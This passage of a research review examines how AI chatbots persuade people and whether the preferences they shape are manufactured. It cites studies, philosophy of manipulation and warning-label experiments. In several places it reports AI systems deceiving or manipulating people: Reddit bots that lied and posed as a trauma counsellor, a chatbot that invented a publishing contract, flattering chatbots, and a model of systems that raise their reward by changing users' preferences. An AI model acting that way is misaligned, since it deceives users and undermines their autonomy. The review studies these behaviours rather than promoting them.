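Many people never saw the chatbot's argument. The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks two thirds of the people assigned to the quiet version had not seen a mention of it. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone. By the end, 60% of the quiet group had seen a mention of UBI, but only 44% had seen the chatbot argue its assigned side.

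The argument reached about half of the people who completed the final survey. Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by that share and estimated an effect of 0.068 SD on the people reached. Low exposure therefore explains a twofold difference, but the open conversation had ten times the effect of the quiet version.

| What the researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|
| Quiet version, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 SD |
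| Quiet version, people who heard its argument | 0.068 SD |
| The same, if a chance to raise UBI came up in the last 24 hours | 0.14 SD |
| One open conversation, measured straight afterwards | 0.36 SD |

Timing may explain part of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but measured the effect of some of the quiet arguments weeks later. The third row suggests that more recent arguments worked better, though people who talked about money or work just before the survey may differ from the others.

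Attention probably matters too. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in quiet conversations and 212 in open ones. Someone asking for help with a household budget may also skim a remark about government policy. Seeing more such remarks did not seem to increase the effect. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes did not move further.

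Prior views cannot explain the gap by themselves, because random assignment gave the groups similar views. They could contribute only if they make people more resistant to a passing remark than to a full argument. Velez and colleagues found no sign of this. The quiet version had much the same effect on people with mild and strong views of UBI. The open conversation moved people near the middle of the scale somewhat more, but this difference was not reliable without the roughly 7% who had started neutral. Distance from the middle is also a poor measure of how sure someone is.

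Although the remarks were brief, people in the quiet group were more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 SD) and trying to persuade them (0.13 SD), and they were less willing to keep using it (0.11 SD). A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but more people would notice. It could also train a model specifically to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not try.

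### How much remains after some weeks

Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the quiet version had so little effect. The lasting effect of the open conversation is therefore unknown. A pilot study on the same platform gives some idea of how quickly such effects fade. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 SD while the instructions were in force, 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when the difference could have been due to chance. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.21 after three weeks and 0.06 after nine.

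The change in one belief outlasted the general change in attitude. Eight weeks after the pilot, people who had heard the one-sided case were still about 0.1 SD less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. Conversations that correct false beliefs can also have lasting effects. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a study in which talking to GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, a reduction that remained two months later.

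*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports changes that had not faded two weeks later, whereas the shift in values in the study by Rahman and colleagues had nearly vanished by the next dilemma. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated the immorality of scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change the rating and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and stood at 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

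Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle of the scale, and the chatbot always argued in that direction. This drift does not wear off, so it can look like lasting persuasion. It could even look like growing persuasion, because people remember their first answer better after a few minutes than after two weeks, and so are more likely to repeat it. The average rating of the control scenarios stayed steady, but it combined high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean, but choosing the chatbot's side at random would have been a stronger safeguard. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers also changed inconsistently, and only 47 people returned for the follow-up.

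*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, has the longest follow-up. Participants talked to a GPT-3.5 chatbot about free trade or legal markets in kidneys, subjects on which many people probably have no firm opinion. The chatbot argued from consequences, argued from moral duties, appealed to emotion or told a story. All four methods changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted a week. After seven weeks only the stories still had an effect, yet the overall change across methods was still present at eighteen weeks. Dividing participants among four methods makes each separate result less certain, which helps explain the difference.

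People who vividly remembered talking to the Waterloo chatbot had changed their attitudes more, but remembering its argument accurately made no difference. If the same is true of advice about boots, a hiker could still favour light ones months later without remembering why, which would make it hard for her to check whether the reason was good.

### What people do afterwards

A changed attitude matters less if the person goes on acting as before. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted about seven minutes, and a signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations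 raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second, they also made people 6.1 points more likely to give their charity earnings to the organisation behind the petition.

The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not gain the most signatures. Telling the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign it. It still added 16 points, compared with 24 for a chatbot that could combine all the strategies. The researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing, but with only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could have missed a moderate one.

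Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A chatbot can therefore get someone to act on a leaning without making it stronger. For example, a hiker who already leans towards light boots might buy them tonight instead of thinking about it for another week. But signing a petition is free and takes little effort, and these chatbots were pressing for one particular action. Donations stayed about the same in the experiment by Maier and colleagues, where the AI advisers had no such goal.

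### The dispute over missing effects

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong persuasive effects chatbots have in experiments are not visible outside them. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and did badly. If the advertisements had won over voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot got replies from 1.7% of them, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about 17 to 34 of every 10,000 people contacted. Tadepalli also cites Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations that used ChatGPT and reached almost no real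 audience.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments offer "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have agreed to pay attention and may not hold their views strongly. The low response to the text messages supports this. The election results are weaker evidence, because Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and AI-made advertisements cannot answer a voter's objections as a chatbot can. Polls that were wrong by four points also could not reveal a one-point shift, like the one estimated for the quiet chatbot. Velez and colleagues note that effects as small as theirs could still matter in a close election.

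Linch describes a case in which AI did persuade people outside a paid study. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The AI accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of human users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor, so some of their success may have come from invented experience. Linch still gives more weight to how few effects are visible than to the experiments, and judges AI to be more persuasive overall than an ordinary person but less persuasive than a typical professional.

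AI may persuade voters for less money than ordinary campaign methods, even when the cost of reaching them is included. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, but also cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). With the cost of reaching voters included, the estimate is $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by AI, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods.

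Known cases of misuse don't settle the dispute. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists extremist groups that use AI to recruit and state-linked workers who use it to get hired under false identities, but adds that such examples don't show how effective the influence is. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) replies to the sceptics that AI may soon persuade better than any human and could entrench preferences people would not have reached with more careful reflection. The absence of large effects today is compatible with that forecast but doesn't support it.

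### From political arguments to requests for advice

Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media, and Velez and colleagues studied a political view that most participants already held. Neither tested people who ask a chatbot for advice because they do not know what they want, so applying these results to such people is an inference.

Most of the obstacles that limited the quiet chatbot are absent when a hiker asks a chatbot which boots to buy. She has chosen the topic, so the chatbot does not have to wait for an opening, and she will probably read the whole answer because she asked for it. She may also have no view for the answer to contradict. In these respects she is more like the Reddit users who invited counterarguments than like someone who meets a remark about UBI while planning a budget. The effect of the open conversation, 0.36 SD, is therefore probably a better guide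 to how much a chatbot could change her preference than the effect of the quiet version.

People rarely ask chatbots how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, for the last week of September 2026. About one in 200 American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation.

The effect on the hiker may also be smaller. The researchers told the open chatbot to argue for one side, but an ordinary shopping assistant may have no side to argue for. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot that merely showed sponsored books first had little influence. The averaging model predicts that someone without a settled view will move further, but the field experiment could not test this well because only 99 people in the quiet group had started out neutral.

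If the influence of a chatbot's suggestion fades over time, that would protect a shopper less than a voter. The shopper may order boots ten minutes after the conversation, while a voter may have weeks to forget an argument or hear the other side. Fading matters more for choices people can easily revise, such as what to cook or which podcasts to follow, unless they ask the chatbot again each time.

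## What makes a preference manufactured

A hiker who still wants light boots a month after a chatbot suggested them may have found out what suits her, or she may have picked up a preference that mainly benefits the company behind the chatbot. Either kind of preference could last just as long and feel the same to her. Economists argued over a similar question about advertising in the 1950s and 1960s, and philosophers have proposed several tests of whether a desire is really a person's own. Most of these tests work poorly when the person wanted nothing in particular to begin with.

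### Wants that come from outside

Economists usually justify making more goods by pointing out that people want them. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) objected that this justification fails if production also creates the wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Finding the goods that calm him would be worthwhile. But if he had raised the demons himself, and satisfying them only stirred them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. The dependence effect is Galbraith's name for the way wants depend on the process that satisfies them. It can work passively, when people want what their neighbours have, or actively, through advertising.

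Galbraith thought it circular for a producer to justify making a product by citing a want that selling the product created. He did not object to odd or frivolous wants in themselves. He also thought that advertising works only on people so far from need that "they do not already know what they want", since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. This claim is too strong, because the chatbots in the political experiments also swayed people who already had a preference, but it fits the first-time hiker.

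Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed with Galbraith that most wants come from outside a person, but denied that this makes them unimportant. People are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and they learn to want nearly everything else from those around them. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote one. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and a pupil's love of poetry still has value when a teacher produced it. If every want that came from outside were unimportant, all art would be unimportant. The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* extends the point to consumer goods, quoting Jobs's 1998 remark that people often "don't know what they want until you show it to them".

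Hayek was right about this, so a preference is not manufactured merely because it came from outside. But he conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because rivals compete for the same customers and people also copy one another. A shopper who makes up her mind in a single conversation with a chatbot has less of this protection. She may never hear from the rivals, and her friends' example helps her less if they asked the same chatbot.

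### Would she have wanted something else?

Any test of whether a preference is manufactured should give sensible answers in four cases. In the first, a friend who hikes tells someone buying boots to try light ones. In the second, a teacher gets a pupil to love Jane Austen. In the third, a shopping chatbot recommends light boots without disclosing that their maker paid for the recommendation. In the fourth, a chatbot told not to recommend anything happens to list weight first when describing boots. Each person had no relevant preference beforehand and has one afterwards. Most people would probably call only the third preference manufactured.

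The simplest test of whether a preference is manufactured is whether the person would have wanted something else without the influence. This test is far too broad, because it would include the pupil who might never have opened *Emma* without the teacher and the hiker who might have bought heavy boots without her friend. It also misses some paid recommendations, because the maker may have paid to have a pair recommended that the hiker would have come to want anyway.

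When someone is still constructing a preference, the test has the same problem as the search for a neutral helper, because there may be no single pair she would "otherwise" have wanted. Researchers can estimate how many people in a group an influence swayed, as Werner and colleagues did, but not whether it swayed a particular shopper.

### Was the influence hidden?

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, and explains it with the manager of a car dealership who wants her staff to work late. She persuades them if she argues that summer shoppers come late, or offers overtime pay, because they can consider what she says and refuse. She coerces them if she threatens their jobs. That leaves them one acceptable option, but they understand their situation and decide to give in. If she makes the same threat but has no power to fire anyone,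 she manipulates them, because they no longer understand how she is influencing them. Manipulation does not always require a falsehood, since a manager who knows her staff's weaknesses could exploit them by mentioning only true facts.

Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from bad influence. Suppose a man loves martinis but ought not to drink. If his friends openly tempt him with martinis, the decision to drink is still his own on this account. Now suppose other friends, who know he worries about his weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. If he then decides not to drink, they have manipulated him, even though he agrees it is the better choice. The philosopher Robert Noggle would judge the cases differently, because he defines manipulation as pushing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be.

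The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can say precisely what must be hidden, since people never know everything that affects their choices. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues answer that people depend on reliable assumptions, such as that health officials put the warnings there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would have been hidden in the relevant sense.

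A hiker similarly assumes that a chatbot brings up weight because weight matters on her route. In the case of the paid recommendation, that assumption is false, so the influence is hidden. The friend's tip and the teacher's lessons are open. The chatbot with no stake in her choice is harder to classify. The hiker does not realise that the order of a list can affect what she wants, but nobody arranged the order to influence her. Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if someone intended to hide it, so by their definition an accidental slant is not manipulation, even if it changes what she wants just as much.

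Whether an influence is hidden is therefore a good test of manipulation, but it isn't enough to determine whether a preference is manufactured. The man who gave up martinis, for example, got help with a goal he already had. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden at all. In one proposed counterexample, an employee competing for a promotion openly tempts his rival, a coworker recovering from alcoholism, to relapse. Susser and colleagues reply that the coworker has either given in to an irresistible temptation, which is coercion, or acted on bad reasons.

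### Would she disown the preference?

The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that whether a desire is autonomous depends on its history. According to Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), Christman's first condition is that the person did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Christman also required that nothing stopped her from reflecting properly and that her reflection was at least minimally rational. If the hiker saw a full record of how she came to want light boots, the friend's tip would probably not bother her, but the payment might.

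This fits the four cases well, but the answer can depend on the preference being examined. The hiker already likes light boots by the time she reads the record, so she may be glad that somebody paid to bring them to her attention. People can also defend preferences they never had, as the choice-blindness experiments showed. A shopper who hates advertising might make the opposite error and disown a preference for boots that suit her, just because an advertisement was involved.

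Harry Frankfurt's account, first set out in 1971, depends only on a person's present desires, not on how she came to have them. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) summarises it as the view that a desire is a person's own if she has a higher-order desire to have it and act on it, and no still higher desire against that. On this account, a smoker's craving for cigarettes is not his own if he wishes it had no power over him.

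Few people have higher-order desires about the weight of their boots, so the account often gives no answer for small purchases. It has a different problem with larger matters, because an influence could produce the endorsement as well as the desire. A chatbot might persuade someone to want a career in sales and also to admire people who want one. McKenna (2012) discusses a family of arguments about free will built on extreme cases of this kind, in which someone covertly gives a person all the attitudes she then acts on. Her desires would fit together perfectly, and she would endorse them all.

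### Whose ends did it serve?

The remaining test is whether the influence served someone else's ends. The paid recommendation clearly did. But benefiting the adviser cannot be enough to make a preference manufactured, because many good advisers, including teachers and boot fitters, also earn a living from their advice. The paid chatbot is different because the boot maker's money determined which boots it recommended. If a heavy-boot company had paid more, the hiker would have heard about ankle support. A teacher's salary doesn't depend on which novelist the pupil comes to love.

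| Test | Friend's tip | Teacher | Undisclosed paid recommendation | Chatbot with no side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might she have wanted something else? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did someone hide the influence? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Would she disown the preference on learning its history? | Unlikely | Unlikely | Quite possibly | Possibly |
| Did someone else's gain decide what she came to want? | No | No | Yes | No |

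The paid recommendation meets the conditions in both the second and fourth rows, but other cases meet only one. The friends who posted articles about calories hid their influence and gained nothing from it. A boot company that advertises under its own name serves itself openly, and a hiker who knows this and still likes the boots has accepted the influence. A preference is manufactured when it comes from an influence that serves someone else's ends and that the person did not knowingly accept. If a publisher secretly paid the teacher to teach only its own novelists, the pupil's taste would start to look manufactured too.

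This definition can be tested even when a person had no earlier preference. Nobody can find out what the hiker would have wanted without the chatbot, but someone with access to the system could find out what the chatbot would have recommended without the payment. The definition also does not require anyone to have intended the influence. If a company trains a chatbot on customers' ratings and the chatbot learns to praise expensive boots, the company gains and the hiker is unaware of the influence, even though no employee planned it. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation.

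### Preferences that people adapt

A preference can also suit someone else even though nobody produced it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously scaling down their wants to what they can get. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Similarly, a hiker who finds that no shop stocks heavy boots in her size may decide she never liked them.

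A person forms an adaptive preference because her options are limited and she wants to avoid frustration. Elster treated manipulation as a separate process, even though people in power may benefit when others resign themselves to having little. He also thought adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the limit is removed. If a shop starts stocking heavy boots in her size, the hiker may find she likes them after all. But if a chatbot produced her preference for light boots by praising them, new stock probably would not reverse it, because no such limit caused the preference.

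A preference can be both adaptive and manufactured. If a chatbot falsely told the hiker that heavy boots were out of stock, she might come to like light boots because she believed she couldn't get heavy ones. A chatbot that simply never mentioned heavy boots would be a different case, because she can't adapt to the lack of an option she doesn't know about.

### If she wanted nothing, what was wronged?

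Suppose the hiker had no view about weight, the paid chatbot led her to want light boots, and she is happy with them. It is not obvious that she has anything to complain about. The argument that she has not can be set out in four steps:

1. Changing what someone wants wrongs her only if it overrides something she already wanted.
2. The hiker had no preference between light and heavy boots.
3. So the chatbot overrode nothing when it led her to want light ones.
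4. Therefore it did not wrong her.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone. The hiker may have had no preference about boots but still wanted honest advice, or wanted to keep her money. If the chatbot ignored either wish, it overrode something she wanted. This reply fails if she had never thought about how a chatbot earns money and the two pairs cost the same and protect her feet equally well. In that case, anyone who thinks the chatbot wronged her has to reject step 1 and name some other wrong.

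One possible answer is that she lost the chance to form a preference of her own. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue similarly in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) that online manipulation harms people's autonomy more deeply than their finances. The objection is that she would never have formed the preference alone. Without the chatbot, a magazine or the display nearest the shop door might have shaped it instead. Susser and colleagues themselves call the uninfluenced person a fiction and adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people are only part authors of their lives.

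The lost chance may not matter much either. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, which rests on reasons, from picking, which does not. According to Ben-Menahem (2020) in *Changing one's mind*, they considered it perfectly rational to pick one of several identical cans of pickles, or to save time by picking a hotel without comparing it with others. A hiker who would have picked her boots this way has lost little if a chatbot picked them for her, while someone who would have spent a month thinking about a career has lost much more.

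A second candidate is deception. If the chatbot lied about the boots, it wronged her whether or not she had a preference, and it would have wronged her even if she had ignored the lie and bought nothing. The wrong of lying is therefore not specific to manufacturing preferences. Paid influence also doesn't always involve a lie, as Li's headphone example showed.

She might instead have ended up worse off. This is the easiest wrong to prove when everyone shares a standard for judging the outcome, as with the investors whom a chatbot led to the more expensive fund provider. Without such a standard, someone has to define "worse" for a person who approves of the result because of her new preference. The outcome can also be good even when the influence was objectionable, as it was for the man who gave up martinis.

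The last candidate is dependence. If the hiker gets used to asking a chatbot what she wants, she may become less able to work it out herself, and the company would gain power over her later choices. But people depend on doctors and mountain guides without being wronged, and an honest chatbot could make her just as dependent as a paid one. A single conversation about boots is also very unlikely to make her dependent.

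None of these covers a case in which the boots suit her, the chatbot told no lies and she never uses it again. Suppose a trustee manages money for a child too young to have opinions about investments. Two funds are equally good, and the trustee takes a secret payment to choose one of them. The child had no preference and loses no money, but the trustee has still treated her badly, because he was supposed to act on her behalf and acted on someone else's instead. This is a reason to reject step 1, since it shows that a person can have a claim on how an adviser decides before she has any view about what the adviser should choose.

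The claim depends on the chatbot having presented itself as an adviser, since people don't expect a billboard to consider their interests. The claim also no longer holds if the hiker knows about the payment and is content to continue. The wrong is slight for one pair of boots, and many people wouldn't mind it. It is more serious when the decision matters more to her, or when one company makes the decision for millions of people.

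### Better off by whose judgment?

Another approach is to ask whether the person is satisfied, regardless of how the preference formed. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularised the word "nudge" for influences that leave every option open, say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein sorts the cases into three groups. In the first, people already know what they want, like a man with heart disease who is glad of text messages reminding him to take his pills. In the second, they know they lack self-control, like a smoker who wants to quit.

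The third group contains people like the hiker. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose default health plan is cheap and has limited cover. She likes it and has no interest in switching. If her default were an expensive plan with better cover, she would like that one instead. He also imagines Thomas, who is unsure whether to have an operation. Thomas agrees to it if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and declines if his doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Mary and Thomas would both judge themselves better off whichever way others nudged them.

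Sunstein concedes that the standard does not give a single answer in such cases, though it still rules out nudges whose results people dislike. To choose between the remaining options, he would study people's welfare directly or look at what informed people choose when they must choose actively. For the hiker, the second method could mean asking which boots experienced walkers buy for similar routes, though their tastes may differ from hers.

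The economist Robert Sugden doubts that even the satisfaction is stable. In a reply to Sunstein (2018), he imagines Thomas on his way to the operating theatre, looking at a medical website that stresses the risks his doctor played down. Thomas may now wish he had refused the operation. If his judgment depends on how people present the facts, they cannot use it to decide how to present them. Sugden also rejects the idea that Thomas has a stable, hidden preference that correcting his errors would reveal.

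Sugden's example suggests a check that works even when someone had no earlier preference. The hiker could read the best case for heavy boots before she buys the light pair. If she still wants the light pair, her preference at least does not depend on having heard only one side. If she changes her mind with each new page, she has learned that she is still undecided, whatever the chatbot says about her priorities.

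### When a system can change its own target

The difficulty becomes sharper when an AI system learns from people's satisfaction, because it can raise its score by changing what satisfies them. Suppose the hiker would rate two pairs of boots as follows, out of 10, depending on what the chatbot has talked about:

| When she rates the boots | Light pair | Heavy pair |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 4 | 6 |
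| After hearing about weight | 9 | 5 |
| After hearing about ankle support | 3 | 7 |

She buys whichever pair she rates higher at the end, which is the light pair if the chatbot talks about weight and the heavy pair if it talks about ankle support. By her earlier preference, the chatbot should talk about ankle support, since the heavy pair was worth 6 to her and the light pair 4. By her later preference, it should talk about weight, because she ends up with boots she rates at 9 instead of 7.

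Without the first row, she has no earlier preference. After either conversation, she rates the pair she bought 4 points above the other, so both outcomes meet Sunstein's standard. Favouring the light pair because it scores 9 rather than 7 assumes that a point means the same after both conversations, and it rewards whichever conversation creates more enthusiasm. If the shop earns $40 on the light pair and $10 on the heavy one, it can talk about weight and truthfully report that the customer is delighted. It has the most freedom to do this with customers who did not know what they wanted.

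Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a general version of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers often model an AI system's task as a series of steps. At each step the system takes an action, the action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The system learns to get the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the system can influence how the person will score its later actions.

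In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his original state of mind, Bob would score each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a believer, who would score each further showing at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the totals for three showings in a row depend on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose preference scores each step | Calculation | Total |
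|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preference | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
| Bob's preference at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 | +100 |
| Bob's final preference | +100 + 100 + 100 | +300 |

The system should leave Bob alone under the first method but convert him under the other two. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best under every preference the person could come to have. They argue that training chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies resembles the third method, because people rate each reply after it has affected them.

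Relying on the original preference does not solve the problem either. If Bob had believed conspiracy theories when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep showing them to him and would draw him back if he began to doubt them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Making a system plan less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but leaves others, such as the incentive to show clickbait, which brings an immediate reward and disappoints people later.

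The numbers also don't show whether an influence is good or bad. A pupil who dislikes Austen, takes a course and then loves her has the same pattern of scores as Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, so a designer has to judge which changes are legitimate. Hayek made essentially the same point about teachers.

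Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preference should count, and find that each either permits objectionable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Under their most careful proposal, a system may act only if, by every preference the person could come to hold, the result is at least as good as if it had done nothing. If the hiker in the first table would have bought the heavy pair without a chatbot, the chatbot may not steer her to the light pair, because it is worse by her earlier preference. If she would have bought a leaking pair that she would rate at 1 in any state of mind, the chatbot may steer her to either the heavy pair or the light one. The rule protects her from a bad result, but it doesn't determine which good pair the chatbot should steer her to.

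The model also has no natural way to represent a person without an earlier preference, because every state of mind has a score for every outcome. Giving both pairs a score of zero would describe an indifferent shopper, not one who has never considered them.

### Choices that change the chooser

*Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) examines decisions that change the person who makes them, such as whether to marry or have children. Buying boots does not usually do this. Ullmann-Margalit calls a decision "opting" when it transforms the person, cannot be undone, is made with full awareness, and leaves the person still affected by the life they did not choose. She contrasts opting with converting, which is a sudden and dramatic change of outlook, and with drifting, which is taking small steps without noticing where they lead.

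One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He had not wanted to acquire the preferences he ended up with, but once he had them, he approved of them. She asks who should judge whether he decided rightly. Unlike the hiker, he had a clear earlier preference, yet it did not settle the question. Someone who has no clear view and asks a chatbot whether to have children lacks even an earlier preference to judge the decision by.

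Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI can make people feel that they are opting when they are really converting or drifting. A student who asks which career would suit her might get a ranked list, a plan for the first choice and encouragement at every step. She had options and nobody forced her, but the plan may look settled before she has had time to test whether she wants that life. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets always shape ambitions, but worries that an AI system can turn a vague interest into a definite path too quickly, before she has tried it, been disappointed and revised her view.

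One case in the paper is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poetry in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and named a place where he could meet an agent to sign it. When no agent came, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. He had plainly been deceived and had made plans based on the deception, but it is unclear whether his hopes were manufactured in the sense used here, because nobody seems to have gained by sending him to the meeting.

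Ji distinguishes the illusion of opting from manipulation because the illusion can occur without anyone exploiting a weakness. That makes the idea useful for chatbots that aren't steering users toward a particular choice, but also hard to test. The paper reports no experiment, and a student who drifts into a career on a chatbot's advice might have drifted into one on her uncle's advice. Ji also grants that someone can be satisfied with a life she drifted into and find one she opted for painful, so her regret or contentment wouldn't show whether she had drifted or opted.

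People can question a new outlook even after they have begun to judge by it. Ullmann-Margalit argued that nobody can give reasons for her most basic values, since all her reasons start from them. Ben-Menahem objects that people's beliefs are much less orderly than this, and that they often come to doubt an ideal, such as communism or life on a kibbutz, after seeing its results. A person can likewise come to doubt a preference that a chatbot helped to form. This is easier with boots that give her blisters within a week than with a career, where disappointment may take ten years and other paths may have closed by then.

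## Warnings, design choices and law

A hiker who buys boots on a chatbot's bad advice may not find out it was bad until she gets blisters. A warning, a better-designed chatbot or a law could protect her before she buys. Researchers usually count a safeguard as a success if it keeps people closer to their initial view. A hiker with no initial view about boots can't be protected that way, so she needs safeguards that help her decide how far to trust the advice or help her compare the options.

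### Warnings about bias and flattery

In the autocomplete experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, the researchers warned some people that the assistant was biased, either before or after they used it, but their attitudes still shifted. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman told Scientific American. A writer can't learn from such a warning what she would have thought without the assistant. If she had a firm opinion beforehand, she could return to it, but if she formed her opinion while writing, she has no earlier one to return to.

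Warnings about flattery lowered people's opinion of a chatbot but did not make them resist its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. One group saw no banner, and a second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner said that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The last two banners lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 SD and made people less inclined to use the chatbot again. But people stayed about as convinced that they had been in the right, and they were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

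Everyone in this experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so the results cannot show how much it influenced them, or how much of that influence the banners could have removed. The margin of error also does not rule out a reduction of up to 0.2 SD in how right people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and none of the banners changed that feeling. But the participants already had a side in their conflict, so a hiker with no side to take might respond differently.

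### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

Warnings have worked better when they told people that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them than when they only identified it as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI. It rose by only 6.3 points when the label also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and quoted those instructions. The plain AI label probably failed because 98% of people who saw no label also knew they had talked to an AI.

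Even a general warning can help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that companies or others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may emphasise one side. The warnings reduced attitude change by about 48%. When the results were pooled in points, the reduction was roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. The chatbot usually argued against a person's first answer, so some of the change without a warning was probably regression to the mean, which no warning could prevent. The warnings may therefore have removed more than 48% of the real persuasion.

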